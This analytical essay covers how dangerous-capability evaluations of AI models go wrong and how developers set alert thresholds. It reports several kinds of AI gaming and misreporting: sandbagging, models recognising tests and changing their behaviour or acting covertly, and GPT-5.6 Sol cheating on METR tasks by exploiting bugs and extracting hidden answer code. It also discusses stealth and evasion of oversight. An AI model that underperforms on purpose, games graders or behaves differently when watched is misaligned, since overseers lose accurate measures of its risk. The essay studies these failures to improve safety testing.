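A model may be able to do a task that it refuses. If it refuses 80% of the tasks in a test and completes half of the rest, it scores 10%, although its success rate on the tasks it attempts is 50%. Anyone who bypasses the refusals or steals the model might get a success rate close to 50%.

*LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of requests for help with crimes, attributes one small model's low harmfulness scores mainly to refusals, which made up 63% to 92% of its responses, depending on the method of attack. When an attack got past the refusals, the model's answers were about as specific as those of larger models. *MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, counts refusals as failures by default but also publishes scores that give credit for refusing when that is the safe response. Neither score measures ability, but comparing the two shows how much refusals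 affect the results. To measure ability directly, testers need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, such as the one SecureBio used for some of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

People may also find better ways to use a model after its release. *The Elicitation Game* notes that researchers have sometimes discovered abilities long after a model came out. It compared elicitation methods on models that its researchers had trained to hide an ability. Fine-tuning worked best, and putting worked examples in the prompt was fairly effective. But *When does capability elicitation bound risk* points out that even fine-tuning can fail, because a model may do better with its own strategies than by imitating human demonstrations, or may need more demonstrations than the testers have.

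A clean result therefore applies only to the elicitation methods the testers tried. A company that runs the model on its own servers can retest it when a better method appears, and can allow for later gains by setting its alert threshold to trigger early.

### Models that recognise a test

Many models can tell a test from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked questions to find out whether they could tell the two apart. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 50% for a model that guesses. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and the newest model from each of the three main companies did better than its predecessors. But Li and colleagues prompted the models to make the distinction, so the scores don't measure how often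 models think about it unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Zvi also notes that scores on some biological tests fell slightly, and worries that the model may have recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose. The drop could have an innocent explanation. OpenAI rated the model High for biological and chemical capabilities despite the lower scores.

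A model that recognises it is being tested might score too low because it does less well than it could, or too high because it uses its knowledge of the test to find a shortcut. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI. In these experiments, changing how much a model reasoned about being tested also changed how often it acted covertly. This is evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour, but not that current models hide dangerous abilities.

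Deliberate underperformance, called sandbagging, is hard to detect. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked testers to identify which of five models had been built to underperform. The testers classified one model correctly at first, and two once they could train the models. Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved the other models too.

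Training is an unreliable way to catch sandbagging, but it can still help with a threshold decision, which depends on what the model can do rather than why it scored badly. If training on one correct example raises a score sharply, the first score was probably too low, whatever the reason. The method may not work as well on models that learned to underperform without being trained to. It also requires a correct example, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody can provide one for an undiscovered kind of attack.

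### Scores that are too high

Models can also score too high on a test because its answers were in their training data. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems in some field, but its training data included the answers to 30 of the test's 100 questions. It gets those 30 right, along with 28 of the other 70, and scores 58%. A cut-off at 50% then produces a false alarm, and repeating the same questions will not correct it. Testers can check for this by writing new questions of similar difficulty and keeping them private. A score near 40% on the new questions would suggest that leaked answers had raised the old score.

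*The Evaluation Differential* describes how a model with internet access can recognise a benchmark and look up its answer key, even if it hasn't memorised any answers. The score then partly measures skill at web research and at exploiting the test.

Simplified tasks can have a similar effect. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to mark them. He also argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models doing much worse on real, messier work than forecasts based on benchmarks predict. Some of that gap may come from the forecasts rather than the benchmarks, because extending a trend adds its own errors.

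METR has tried to include less tidy tasks in its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its updated results in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design tests of AI systems in one of the new tasks, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. If automated research depends on the judgement needed to design such tests, a high score on programming tasks alone could cause a false alarm.

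In cybersecurity tests, a simulated network may have nobody watching for intruders, so a model might complete every step of an attack. One of the simulations that McFadyen and colleagues analysed had 32 steps. If real defenders had a 5% chance of noticing an attack of that length at each step, only 19% of attempts would reach the end undetected. The effect depends on the target, since a small organisation may have nobody on watch either.

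### One model, three time horizons

The software that marks a test may accept an answer that the model got by cheating. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method that the task did not allow. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding.

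The result depended on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. The last column uses an invented cut-off of 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Verdict at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No alarm |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Alarm |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported | Alarm |

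METR normally counts cheating as failure, which here would clear the model, while the other two treatments would raise an alarm. A rule that clears a model only if the whole interval is below the cut-off would not clear this one under any of the three treatments, because even the lowest interval extends to 40 hours. More runs under the same conditions would narrow the intervals, but the treatments would still give different results.

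Each of the three ways to score cheating can misstate a model's capability. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at a set of tasks. It solves 20 and fails 20 without cheating, and it cheats on the other 60. Its success rate is 20% if testers count cheating as failure, 80% if they count it as success and 50% if they discard those runs. The true rate, meaning the rate it would have achieved without cheating, could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. Discarding the runs gives the right answer only if the model would have solved half of the 60. If it cheats mainly on tasks it could not otherwise solve, the true rate is closer to 20%.

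Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers 270 hours far beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable measurements, so that figure would be doubtful even if every success had been legitimate.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That was a reasonable use of the evidence, but a trend is least helpful for judging whether a new model has departed from it. To get a better measurement, testers would have to fix the loopholes and run the tasks again. For a cybersecurity threshold, they should also study the cheating, since finding and exploiting a bug in the test environment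 is evidence of hacking ability.

### Whether a low score can be reassuring

Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. Failing a test does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have found the best prompts, tools and training. Testers may also have overlooked a route to harm. On this view, a low score is not strong evidence that a model is safe.

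Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people, where testers need to find only what attackers could get the model to do. Testers might manage this if they have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version without safety training, and if nobody steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current tests meet this standard. They don't extend the exception to a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no person has managed to elicit.

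Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, are more willing to rely on low scores. The researchers, from GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute, show how a developer could argue that a model can't cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. The developer starts with the easiest ways to cause harm, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. It then chooses hacking exercises that represent the necessary skills, and shows that the model scores too low to raise an attacker to a higher level of skill.

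The developer must also justify its elicitation. Goemans and colleagues want the effort to match the attacker, so testing for misuse by amateurs needs less elicitation than testing for misuse by a government's hackers. In the most demanding case, testers keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until no easily corrected failures remain and further work brings little gain. Goemans and colleagues admit that this can still fail, for example because a government may have better training data than the testers, and suggest setting capability thresholds conservatively to allow for it.

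A low score is less reassuring when the model already seems close to the threshold. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* says that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. The earlier cost rule shows why. Suppose weak elicitation reveals the ability in 40% of models past the threshold, strong elicitation reveals it in 90%, and models below the threshold always fail. The table gives the probability that a model is past the threshold after it fails the test.

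| | 5% probability before testing | 30% probability before testing |
|---|---|---|
| After weak elicitation | 3.1% | 20% |
| After strong elicitation | 0.5% | 4.1% |

The earlier limit of 4.8% applies when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. Under that limit, weak elicitation is enough for a model that is probably far from the threshold. A model that may be close needs strong elicitation, which only just meets the limit. If strong elicitation worked on 80% of dangerous models instead of 90%, the last figure would be 7.9% and the developer should raise the alarm.

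Barnett and Thiergart are right that a low score can't prove inability, but a developer following the cost rule needs only a low enough probability, not proof. Their objection is stronger against the 90% figure, because nobody knows how often elicitation succeeds on models that are actually dangerous. Reference models with a known hidden ability, like those in the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, offer only a partial check. The inability argument is most convincing for misuse by unsophisticated attackers when scores are far below the threshold. It is much weaker for harm that a model might cause on its own and for the newest models, since companies already treat several of them as having reached a threshold.

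### What evaluators should record

A reader can't tell from a score alone whether it is more likely to be too high or too low, so the evaluator should record the test conditions that could bias it in either direction.

| What to record | Suggests the score is too low | Suggests the score is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at several computing budgets | Still rising at the largest budget | Reached only with a budget beyond the attacker's means |
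| Tools, attempts and feedback | Attackers would have better ones | Attackers would have worse ones |
| Number of refusals | Testers counted them as failures | |
| Scores on old and new questions | | Much better on the old questions |
| Differences from real conditions | Obstacles that attackers would not face | No defenders, or unrealistically tidy tasks |
| Runs with cheating, and the score under each treatment | Testers counted them as failures | Testers counted them as successes |
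| Scores before and after further training | A few examples raise the score sharply | |

The evaluator should also explain why the model failed. METR (2024) advises testers to separate "spurious" failures, which they could easily fix, from "real" ones with no obvious remedy. If half of the failures come from a broken tool, the score is probably too low. METR also advises testers to use the best-performing version of the model and its scaffolding. Readers also need to know which elicitation methods failed, and the AI Security Institute has its researchers report these negative results. Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to see transcripts of individual runs.

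When some test conditions lower a score and others raise it, evaluators should measure the effects separately instead of assuming that they cancel out. If a model refused some questions and had seen the answers to others, a score of 45% could be too high or too low. Giving new questions to a version of the model that doesn't refuse would remove both problems, and changing one condition at a time would show how much each had affected the score.

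## Placing the alert early enough

Even an accurate test score goes out of date. If a company raises the alarm only when a model reaches the capability threshold, its next model may pass the threshold before the next round of tests. Engineers then need time to install safeguards, while users keep finding ways to get more out of released models.

If an alarm comes late, a company can hold the model back until the safeguards are ready, and the only harm is a delay. But this works only if nobody is using the model yet. It does not help with an update that customers received between two rounds of tests, a model that employees already use, or one that thieves have copied.

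### How wide a margin

The company can instead set an alert threshold far enough below the capability threshold that safeguards are in place before ability reaches the capability threshold. Suppose measured ability doubles every four months, tests are three months apart and safeguards take two months to install. In the worst case, a model scores just below the alert threshold on the day of a test. Its ability then grows for three months until the next test triggers the alert, and for another two months while engineers install the safeguards. Five months is 1.25 doublings, so ability grows by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4. The alert threshold should therefore be about 42% of the capability threshold.

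With tests *i* months apart, safeguards that take *s* months and a doubling time of *d* months, the rule is

alert threshold / capability threshold = 2^(−(*i* + *s*)/*d*)

If the capability threshold were a time horizon of 24 hours, the invented cut-off from the previous section, the alert would go off at a time horizon of about 10 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth in five months | Alert threshold with tests every three months | Alert threshold with monthly tests |
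|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 56% | 71% |
| 4 months | 2.4-fold | 42% | 59% |
| 3 months | 3.2-fold | 31% | 50% |
| 2 months | 5.7-fold | 18% | 35% |

Monthly tests allow a narrower margin because they cut two months from the wait. Building the safeguards in advance, so that engineers only have to switch them on, would also save two months.

A margin that is large enough at one pace of progress can be too small if progress speeds up. If a company sets its alert at 42% of the capability threshold and the doubling time then falls from four months to two, ability can rise from the alert to the capability threshold in two and a half months. With tests three months apart, a model could cross both thresholds between tests.

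The company could guard against this by putting the alert at 18% from the start. But if the doubling time stays at four months, the alert will go off ten months before a model crosses the capability threshold, instead of five. A company that releases a model every two months would then see about five models set off the alert before one crossed, compared with two or three for an alert at 42%.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, whereas capability often jumps when a company finishes a new model. If capability doubles every four months and a new model is finished every six, each model is 2.8 times as capable as the last. A model just under an alert set at 42% of the capability threshold could be followed by one that is 19% past the threshold. The margin must therefore cover at least one step between models, however often the company tests.

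Setting the alert at a percentage of the threshold makes sense only on a scale where scores can keep doubling. A model that scores 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test can't double its score, so a developer using that test would have to forecast the gain in points and subtract it from the cut-off.

### From fixed buffers to alert thresholds

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a margin of this kind. The company planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training compute that also accounts for better training methods, and at least every three months. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer. Effective compute could grow fourfold between two tests, leaving only a factor of 1.5 for everything else. Under the 2024 version, the company would instead informally forecast how much results would improve before the next full round of tests. The 2026 rewrite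 relies on periodic risk reports, such as the August one that METR reviewed.

Google DeepMind still uses alert thresholds. According to its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a model does not reach the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. It tests at fixed intervals and whenever it detects a significant jump in ability. As stated, the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level covers growth between tests but not the time needed to install safeguards. In the example above, this buffer would put the alert at 59% instead of 42%. The company's early mitigations partly make up for the later alert.

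Google DeepMind's framework describes alert thresholds as "marginally earlier" than critical levels, but gives no figure for the margin, the test interval or the expected pace of progress. If the measured capability doubled every four months, an alert at 90% of the critical level would give about 18 days' warning. If progress makes the buffer too small, the company can test more often or move the alert. An alert can rest on expert assessments as well as scores.

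When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff and outside experts assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan, which usually consists of mitigations. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead.

Google DeepMind doesn't fully assess every new version of a model. It first checks whether a version is materially more capable than the last one it fully assessed, so a series of small gains should eventually trigger a new assessment. According to *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the company relied on its assessment of Gemini 3.7 Flash because it found no meaningful new capabilities in the later model. The company's *Model cards* lists the two models' cards with dates 20 days apart.

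### Tracked capability levels

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added tracked capability levels, which, like its alert thresholds, lie below its critical levels. An alert threshold warns that a model may soon be able to cause severe harm, whereas a tracked level is itself a capability threshold, for harm that Google DeepMind calls significant but not severe. Flynn, King and Dragan, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, updated in April 2026), say the purpose is to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

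One tracked level covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model reaches it if the help it gives people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of attacks causing significant harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use facts about its own situation. A model reaches this level if the company cannot rule out that, without further mitigations, the model would significantly undermine human control.

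A model at a tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after mitigation. At a critical level, the company must also write a safety case, a structured argument that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The outside commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the definition of the stealth level vague and criticizes the company for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm. Without that distinction, staff could classify a dangerous model under the less demanding level.

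The framework provides alert thresholds only for critical levels. Tests also measure how close a model is to a tracked level, but without a defined alert, the company may not learn that a model has reached that level until afterward. A late warning matters less for tracked levels than for critical ones because the harm is smaller.

### The Gemini alerts

Google DeepMind's published results up to February 2026 include five alerts, four for cyberattacks and one for CBRN weapons. The table combines results from the company's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) and Gemini 3.1 Pro card. Deep Think is a version of Gemini that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel.

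| Model | Domain | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cyber | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Cyber | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | CBRN | Reached | Undecided at release; later judged not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Cyber | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | CBRN | Not reached under the revised framework | Not reached |
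| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Cyber | Reached | Not reached |

Google DeepMind used two sets of cybersecurity challenges to place Gemini 3 Pro between the alert level and the critical level. The older set tests individual skills, such as exploiting a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It took unintended shortcuts on two, but the company counted them because experts judged that it could probably have solved them properly. The newer set simulates complete attacks with several stages, and Gemini 3 Pro solved none of its 13 challenges.

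That zero offers limited reassurance. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of such attacks, it would be consistent with a model that could solve up to 21% of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was stronger than Gemini 3 Pro, though Google DeepMind still placed it below the critical level. Running it in Deep Think mode did not improve its results.

The CBRN alert shows how one new model could cross the whole buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was the first Gemini model to trigger the alert, and Google DeepMind could not immediately rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. If it had, the alert would have given no advance warning. Google DeepMind released the model in August 2025 with extra mitigations, including usage monitoring and the ability to disable abusive accounts, while it continued to study the question. It later concluded that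 the model had not reached the critical level.

Three months after that release, Gemini 3 Pro did not set off the CBRN alert, although it scored significantly higher on LAB-Bench and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test. In the meantime, Google DeepMind had changed its definition of the critical level. The old definition concerned help with scientific protocols that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. The new one concerns additional expected harm at a severe scale in specific scenarios. Google DeepMind says the revised framework is better calibrated to real-world harm. That may be true, but the company's documents don't show how much more capable a model can now become before the alert goes off. The company kept its CBRN mitigations in place, so an alert set too high would do less damage.

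AI research is the domain where the published scores come closest to showing a rate of growth. On RE-Bench, a set of research tasks where a human-written solution scores 1, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 three months later. Both were below the alert threshold. If the score kept growing at that rate, it would double in 10 to 11 months, and the formula above would put the alert at about 72% of the capability threshold. Two scores are weak evidence of a trend, especially because the later model ran in Deep Think mode.

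### When no crossing follows

An alert threshold is meant to go off before a model reaches the critical level. If Google DeepMind's conclusions are right, all five alerts went off before a model had reached that level, but this alone doesn't make them false alarms. An alert is useful if a later model reaches the critical level soon afterwards and the company has its safeguards ready by then.

By that standard, the cyber alert was at least early. It was on by August 2025, and in February 2026 the company still judged that no Gemini model had reached the critical level. If tests are three months apart and an alert covers one interval, a crossing should follow much sooner than that, unless progress slows. But the company used the time to deploy mitigations, test more often and prepare the harder set of challenges, which would all help if a later model reached that level.

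A variant of the earlier cost rule gives the share of early alerts that must precede a crossing for a response to be worthwhile. Suppose responding to an alert causes a loss of one unit, whether or not a crossing follows, and being unprepared for a crossing causes a loss of 50. Responding is then worthwhile if more than one alert in 50 precedes a crossing, assuming the response prevents the whole 50-unit loss. If each alert instead halted a release, at a loss of 20 units, more than two in five would have to precede a crossing.

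The four cyber alerts are also effectively one continuous alert. After Gemini 2.5 Pro, the company could learn little from another alert on the same test about how much closer the next model had come to the critical level. It now gets that information from results on the harder challenges, so it needs a second alert threshold on those challenges, below the critical level.

A company could make its alerts easier to judge by stating a probability and a period in each one, such as a 30% chance that one of its models will cross the threshold within six months, and later checking how often crossings followed. A later test could detect a crossing even if safeguards had prevented all harm, because safeguards limit what users can do with a model without changing what it is capable of. The company would still need a reliable way to tell whether a model had crossed.

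Without such a record, the people who receive early alerts can easily explain them away. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, warn that under a tight deadline staff may dismiss the first warnings as false positives and then put their effort into justifying the dismissal. Google DeepMind can move an alert threshold, which is reasonable when the alert came too early, but it could also do so to justify dismissing a valid warning. Publishing the old and new values, with the reason for the change, would let outsiders tell which had happened.

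### How long tests take to notice a crossing

The margin calculated earlier assumes that each test measures ability correctly. Bova and colleagues drop that assumption and calculate how likely a set of imperfect tests is to detect that an AI system has crossed a threshold. They place the tests on a single scale, *y*, by the severity of the danger each one detects. A system whose true level is *y*ₜ fails every test above that level. Tests at or below *y*ₜ may detect the system's ability or miss it.

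The detection rate *r*(*y*) describes how good the tests are at each level. Over a short stretch of the scale of length *h*, the chance that they detect the ability is about *r*(*y*) × *h*. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which they detect anything. It falls at or below some level *y* only if every test between *y* and the true level misses. Multiplying the chances of all those misses gives

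*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ

*F*(*y*) is the probability that the estimate is no higher than *y*. The probability that the tests have detected the crossing of a threshold *y*\* is therefore 1 − *F*(*y*\*). If the detection rate is a constant *r*, this is 1 − exp(−*r*(*y*ₜ − *y*\*)).

Bova and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other, on a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. Detection rates of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results.

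| True level | Chance of having noticed the crossing, rate 2 | Chance of having noticed the crossing, rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 5.5 | 63% | 22% |
| 6 | 86% | 39% |
| 7 | 98% | 63% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 92% |

If the true level rises by one each month, the better tests detect the crossing after half a month on average. The weaker tests take about a month and a half when they detect it at all, and have an 8% chance of still missing it when the system reaches level 10.

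Neither set can detect a crossing at the moment it happens, because no test above the threshold can succeed yet. Placing the alert below the threshold gives the tests time to detect the approach. For a 95% chance that the alert has gone off by the time a system reaches the threshold, the alert must be about 3/*r* levels below it, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. With a rate of 2, that is 1.5 levels, which puts the alert at 3.5. With a rate of 0.5, it is six levels, more than the whole distance from zero to the threshold. Poor tests therefore need a wider margin even if progress is slow.

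Tests must also extend beyond the threshold. If the detection rate falls to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has written harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing altogether rises to 9% for the better set and 41% for the weaker one.

Bova and colleagues also examined what happens when a company spends its whole budget on severe dangers. They swapped the rates, so that tests were poor up to level 6 and good beyond it. With a rate of 2 above level 6, the tests nearly always detect the crossing eventually, but about a month later than if they had been good throughout. They also give almost no advance warning. When a system reaches the threshold at level 5, the average estimate is about 1.1, and an alert at level 2 has a 26% chance of having gone off. Adding good tests immediately above the threshold removes the extra delay but does not improve the advance warning.

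In simulations by Bova and colleagues, evaluators who concentrated on tests near the latest estimate of the frontier underestimated the danger by more and more over time, because they chose each new round of tests using estimates that were already too low. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing the budget between tests close to the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. Starting late makes this harder, because the company must write more tests in less time and knows less about where to aim them.

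The calculation has serious limits, most of which Bova and colleagues acknowledge. It puts every danger on one scale, but real harm often requires several abilities together. A system might be expert at exploiting software flaws but unable to stay hidden on a network, so no single level would describe it. The detection rates are also invented; Bova and colleagues looked at real evaluations by METR and Apollo Research but found it too hard to infer rates from them.

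The calculation also leaves out false alarms, because it assumes that no test rates a system above its true level. Real tests can, for instance when a system has already seen the answers. The calculation doesn't account for the drawbacks of an early alert either, so it always favours placing the alert lower. A company has to weigh those drawbacks separately.

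## Combining several indicators into one alarm

Developers rarely rely on one test. For a single weapons threshold, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 a virology quiz, two long virology tasks and a DNA-design test, and the results conflicted. A developer in that position needs a rule, preferably chosen before the results arrive, for combining them into one decision.

### Either test or both

The simplest way to combine indicators is to count how many raise an alarm. Suppose two tests each miss 20% of the models past a threshold and falsely flag 10% of those below it, and their errors are independent. If the developer acts when either test raises an alarm, misses fall to 4% (0.2 × 0.2) because both tests must miss the model, but false alarms rise to 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9) because either test can cause one. If the developer acts only when both tests raise an alarm, false alarms fall to 1% (0.1 × 0.1)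 and misses rise to 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

With a third test of the same quality, the developer can also require two alarms out of three. The last column of the table assumes that 10% of models are past the threshold. It also assumes that a false alarm counts as one unit of loss and a miss as 20.

| Rule | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Loss per 100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% | 49 |
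| Either of two | 4% | 19% | 25 |
| Both of two | 36% | 1% | 73 |
| Any of three | 0.8% | 27% | 26 |
| Two of three | 10% | 2.8% | 23 |

Raising the alarm when at least two of three tests are positive gives fewer misses and fewer false alarms than relying on a single test, because one test's mistake no longer decides the result. If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the best rule would be to act when any of the three tests is positive, with a loss of 32 units against 107 for the two-out-of-three rule.

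All this assumes that the tests measure the same ability. When they measure different abilities, the rule for combining them should depend on the threat. If a threshold covers both chemical and biological weapons, an alarm in either field should be enough. If an attack requires both breaking into a network and staying hidden on it, it makes sense to wait for alarms on both abilities.

Independent tests are hard to design. Two tests may use the same poor tools, or the model may distinguish both from real use. Suppose a shared weakness hides the ability from both tests in 10% of dangerous models, while each test still misses 20% overall. The either-test rule then misses 11%, compared with 4% if the tests were independent. Adding more tests with the same weakness can't bring misses below 10%.

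### Ten chances of a false alarm

If a developer runs ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and acts on any alarm, it will wrongly flag about 40% of the models that are below every threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Statisticians call this the multiple-testing problem.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. Each of the ten tests then gets 0.5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm just under 5%. The correction also increases misses. In the two-curve model with a separation of 1.5, lowering a test's false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% raises its miss rate from 56% to 86%.

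Holm's method is less strict after the first alarm. It compares the most extreme of the ten results with the 0.5% limit, the next with 5%/9, and so on until a result doesn't meet its limit. But it raises a first alarm only when Bonferroni would too, so it doesn't help a developer that halts a release on a single alarm. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of alarms that are false. With ten tests and a 5% limit, it would raise alarms for two results that each had a 1% probability of arising by chance, although neither meets the 0.5% limit. That suits a developer deciding which of many abilities to investigate further.

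Retesting can be better than any of these. The developer repeats only the tests that raised an alarm, using fresh questions, and acts only if the second result confirms the first. If the two rounds are independent, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.25% for each test and 2.5% across all ten, and the miss rate is 80%. Both error rates are lower than with Bonferroni.

A developer that caps misses instead of false alarms doesn't need to correct for the number of tests. Suppose it clears a model only if all ten tests are clean, and each test misses at most 5% of the models past its threshold. A model past any one threshold must still pass the test for that threshold, so its chance of clearance is at most 5% however many other tests there are. But false alarms become more common as tests are added. With a separation of 1.5, almost every safe model would fail at least one of the ten tests, and even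 with a separation of 3, 60% would. Combining a long list of tests with a strict limit on misses is therefore practical only if the individual tests are very good or responding to an alarm takes little effort.

### Weighted scores

Rules that count alarms ignore how close each score was to its cut-off. Take two independent indicators in the two-curve model, each with a cut-off of 1.28. One AI model scores 1.2 on both and sets off no alarms. Another scores 1.3 on the first and 0 on the second, and sets off one. Multiplying each AI model's two likelihood ratios gives 3.9 for the first and 0.74 for the second. The scores are therefore evidence that the first is past the threshold and the second is not, but the either-test rule flags only the second.

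A combined model avoids this by adding the scores, weighted if some indicators are better than others, and applying one cut-off to the total. The table compares miss rates at a fixed false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Indicators and rule | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| One indicator | 41% |
| Two independent, either one past its cut-off | 31% |
| Two independent, both past their cut-offs | 28% |
| Two independent, averaged | 20% |
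| Two with a correlation of 0.8, averaged | 38% |
| Ten with a correlation of 0.8, averaged | 35% |

Averaging two independent indicators halves the misses. With a correlation of 0.8 it barely helps, because the second indicator mostly repeats the first. For *n* equally good indicators with separation *d* and correlation ρ, the average has a separation of

*d* × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ))

The denominator is the design effect used earlier to calculate the smaller effective sample size for repeated runs of one task. The separation can't exceed *d*/√ρ, or 1.68 in this example, however many indicators the developer adds.

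*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which is about people who check the work of automated systems, calculates the separation needed for any pair of error rates. Catching 90% of errors with 5% false alarms requires a separation of 2.93. Four independent indicators, each with a separation of 1.5, would together reach that. If the indicators had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, no number of them would be enough.

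Choosing the weights is also difficult. Suppose a biology test has a separation of 1.5, a general benchmark has one of 0.5, and their correlation is 0.8. A plain average misses 59% of dangerous models, compared with 41% for the biology test alone. The best weights would reduce misses to 27%, but the general benchmark's weight would be negative. In effect, the formula subtracts general ability to measure how unusual the model's skill in biology is. A developer would struggle to explain to a regulator why a higher score on the general benchmark made its model look safer.

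A developer with almost no past cases for estimating weights may settle for weighting the indicators equally. Equal weights are easy to defend but can do worse than the best single indicator, as they do in this example.

### How much benchmarks overlap

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. For language models, one general factor usually explains most of the variation. It accounted for 75% of the variation in ten benchmarks across 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and for almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026). The figure was 65.6% in an earlier study reviewed in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026). These percentages aren't comparable because the studies used different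 models, benchmarks and methods, but they all imply that a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on the others.

Researchers disagree more about how many smaller factors there are. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* kept three. Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight in 44 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied two kinds of test to the same scores and concluded that the number depends on the rule for keeping a factor as well as on the data.

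Zhu asked whether "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks with several steps and tools, measure anything that a general score doesn't. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before the analysis, which used a public leaderboard from July 2026 and focused on 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 main benchmarks. Four of the 12 were economic benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79.

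The structural test kept a factor only if it was larger than 95% of the factors in random data of the same size. The general factor scored 9.53, well above its cutoff of 1.79. The next factor scored 0.91, below its cutoff of 1.57, so by this test there is only one capability, and the economic benchmarks do not form a second.

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the economic scores, while three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it also appeared on most of the non-economic benchmarks. It held for linear methods but reversed for methods based on decision trees, which fitted the economic scores less well.

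Zhu attributes the disagreement between the two tests to their different standards. A second factor has to explain a lot of variation to pass the structural test, but a small, consistent gain is enough to pass the predictive one. The predictive test is more useful for a capability threshold, because a developer wants to know whether a general score would give warning of a particular ability. The general score left nearly a quarter of the variation unexplained, though some of that must be noise. None of Zhu's 12 benchmarks tests weapons knowledge, where the unexplained share could be larger or smaller.

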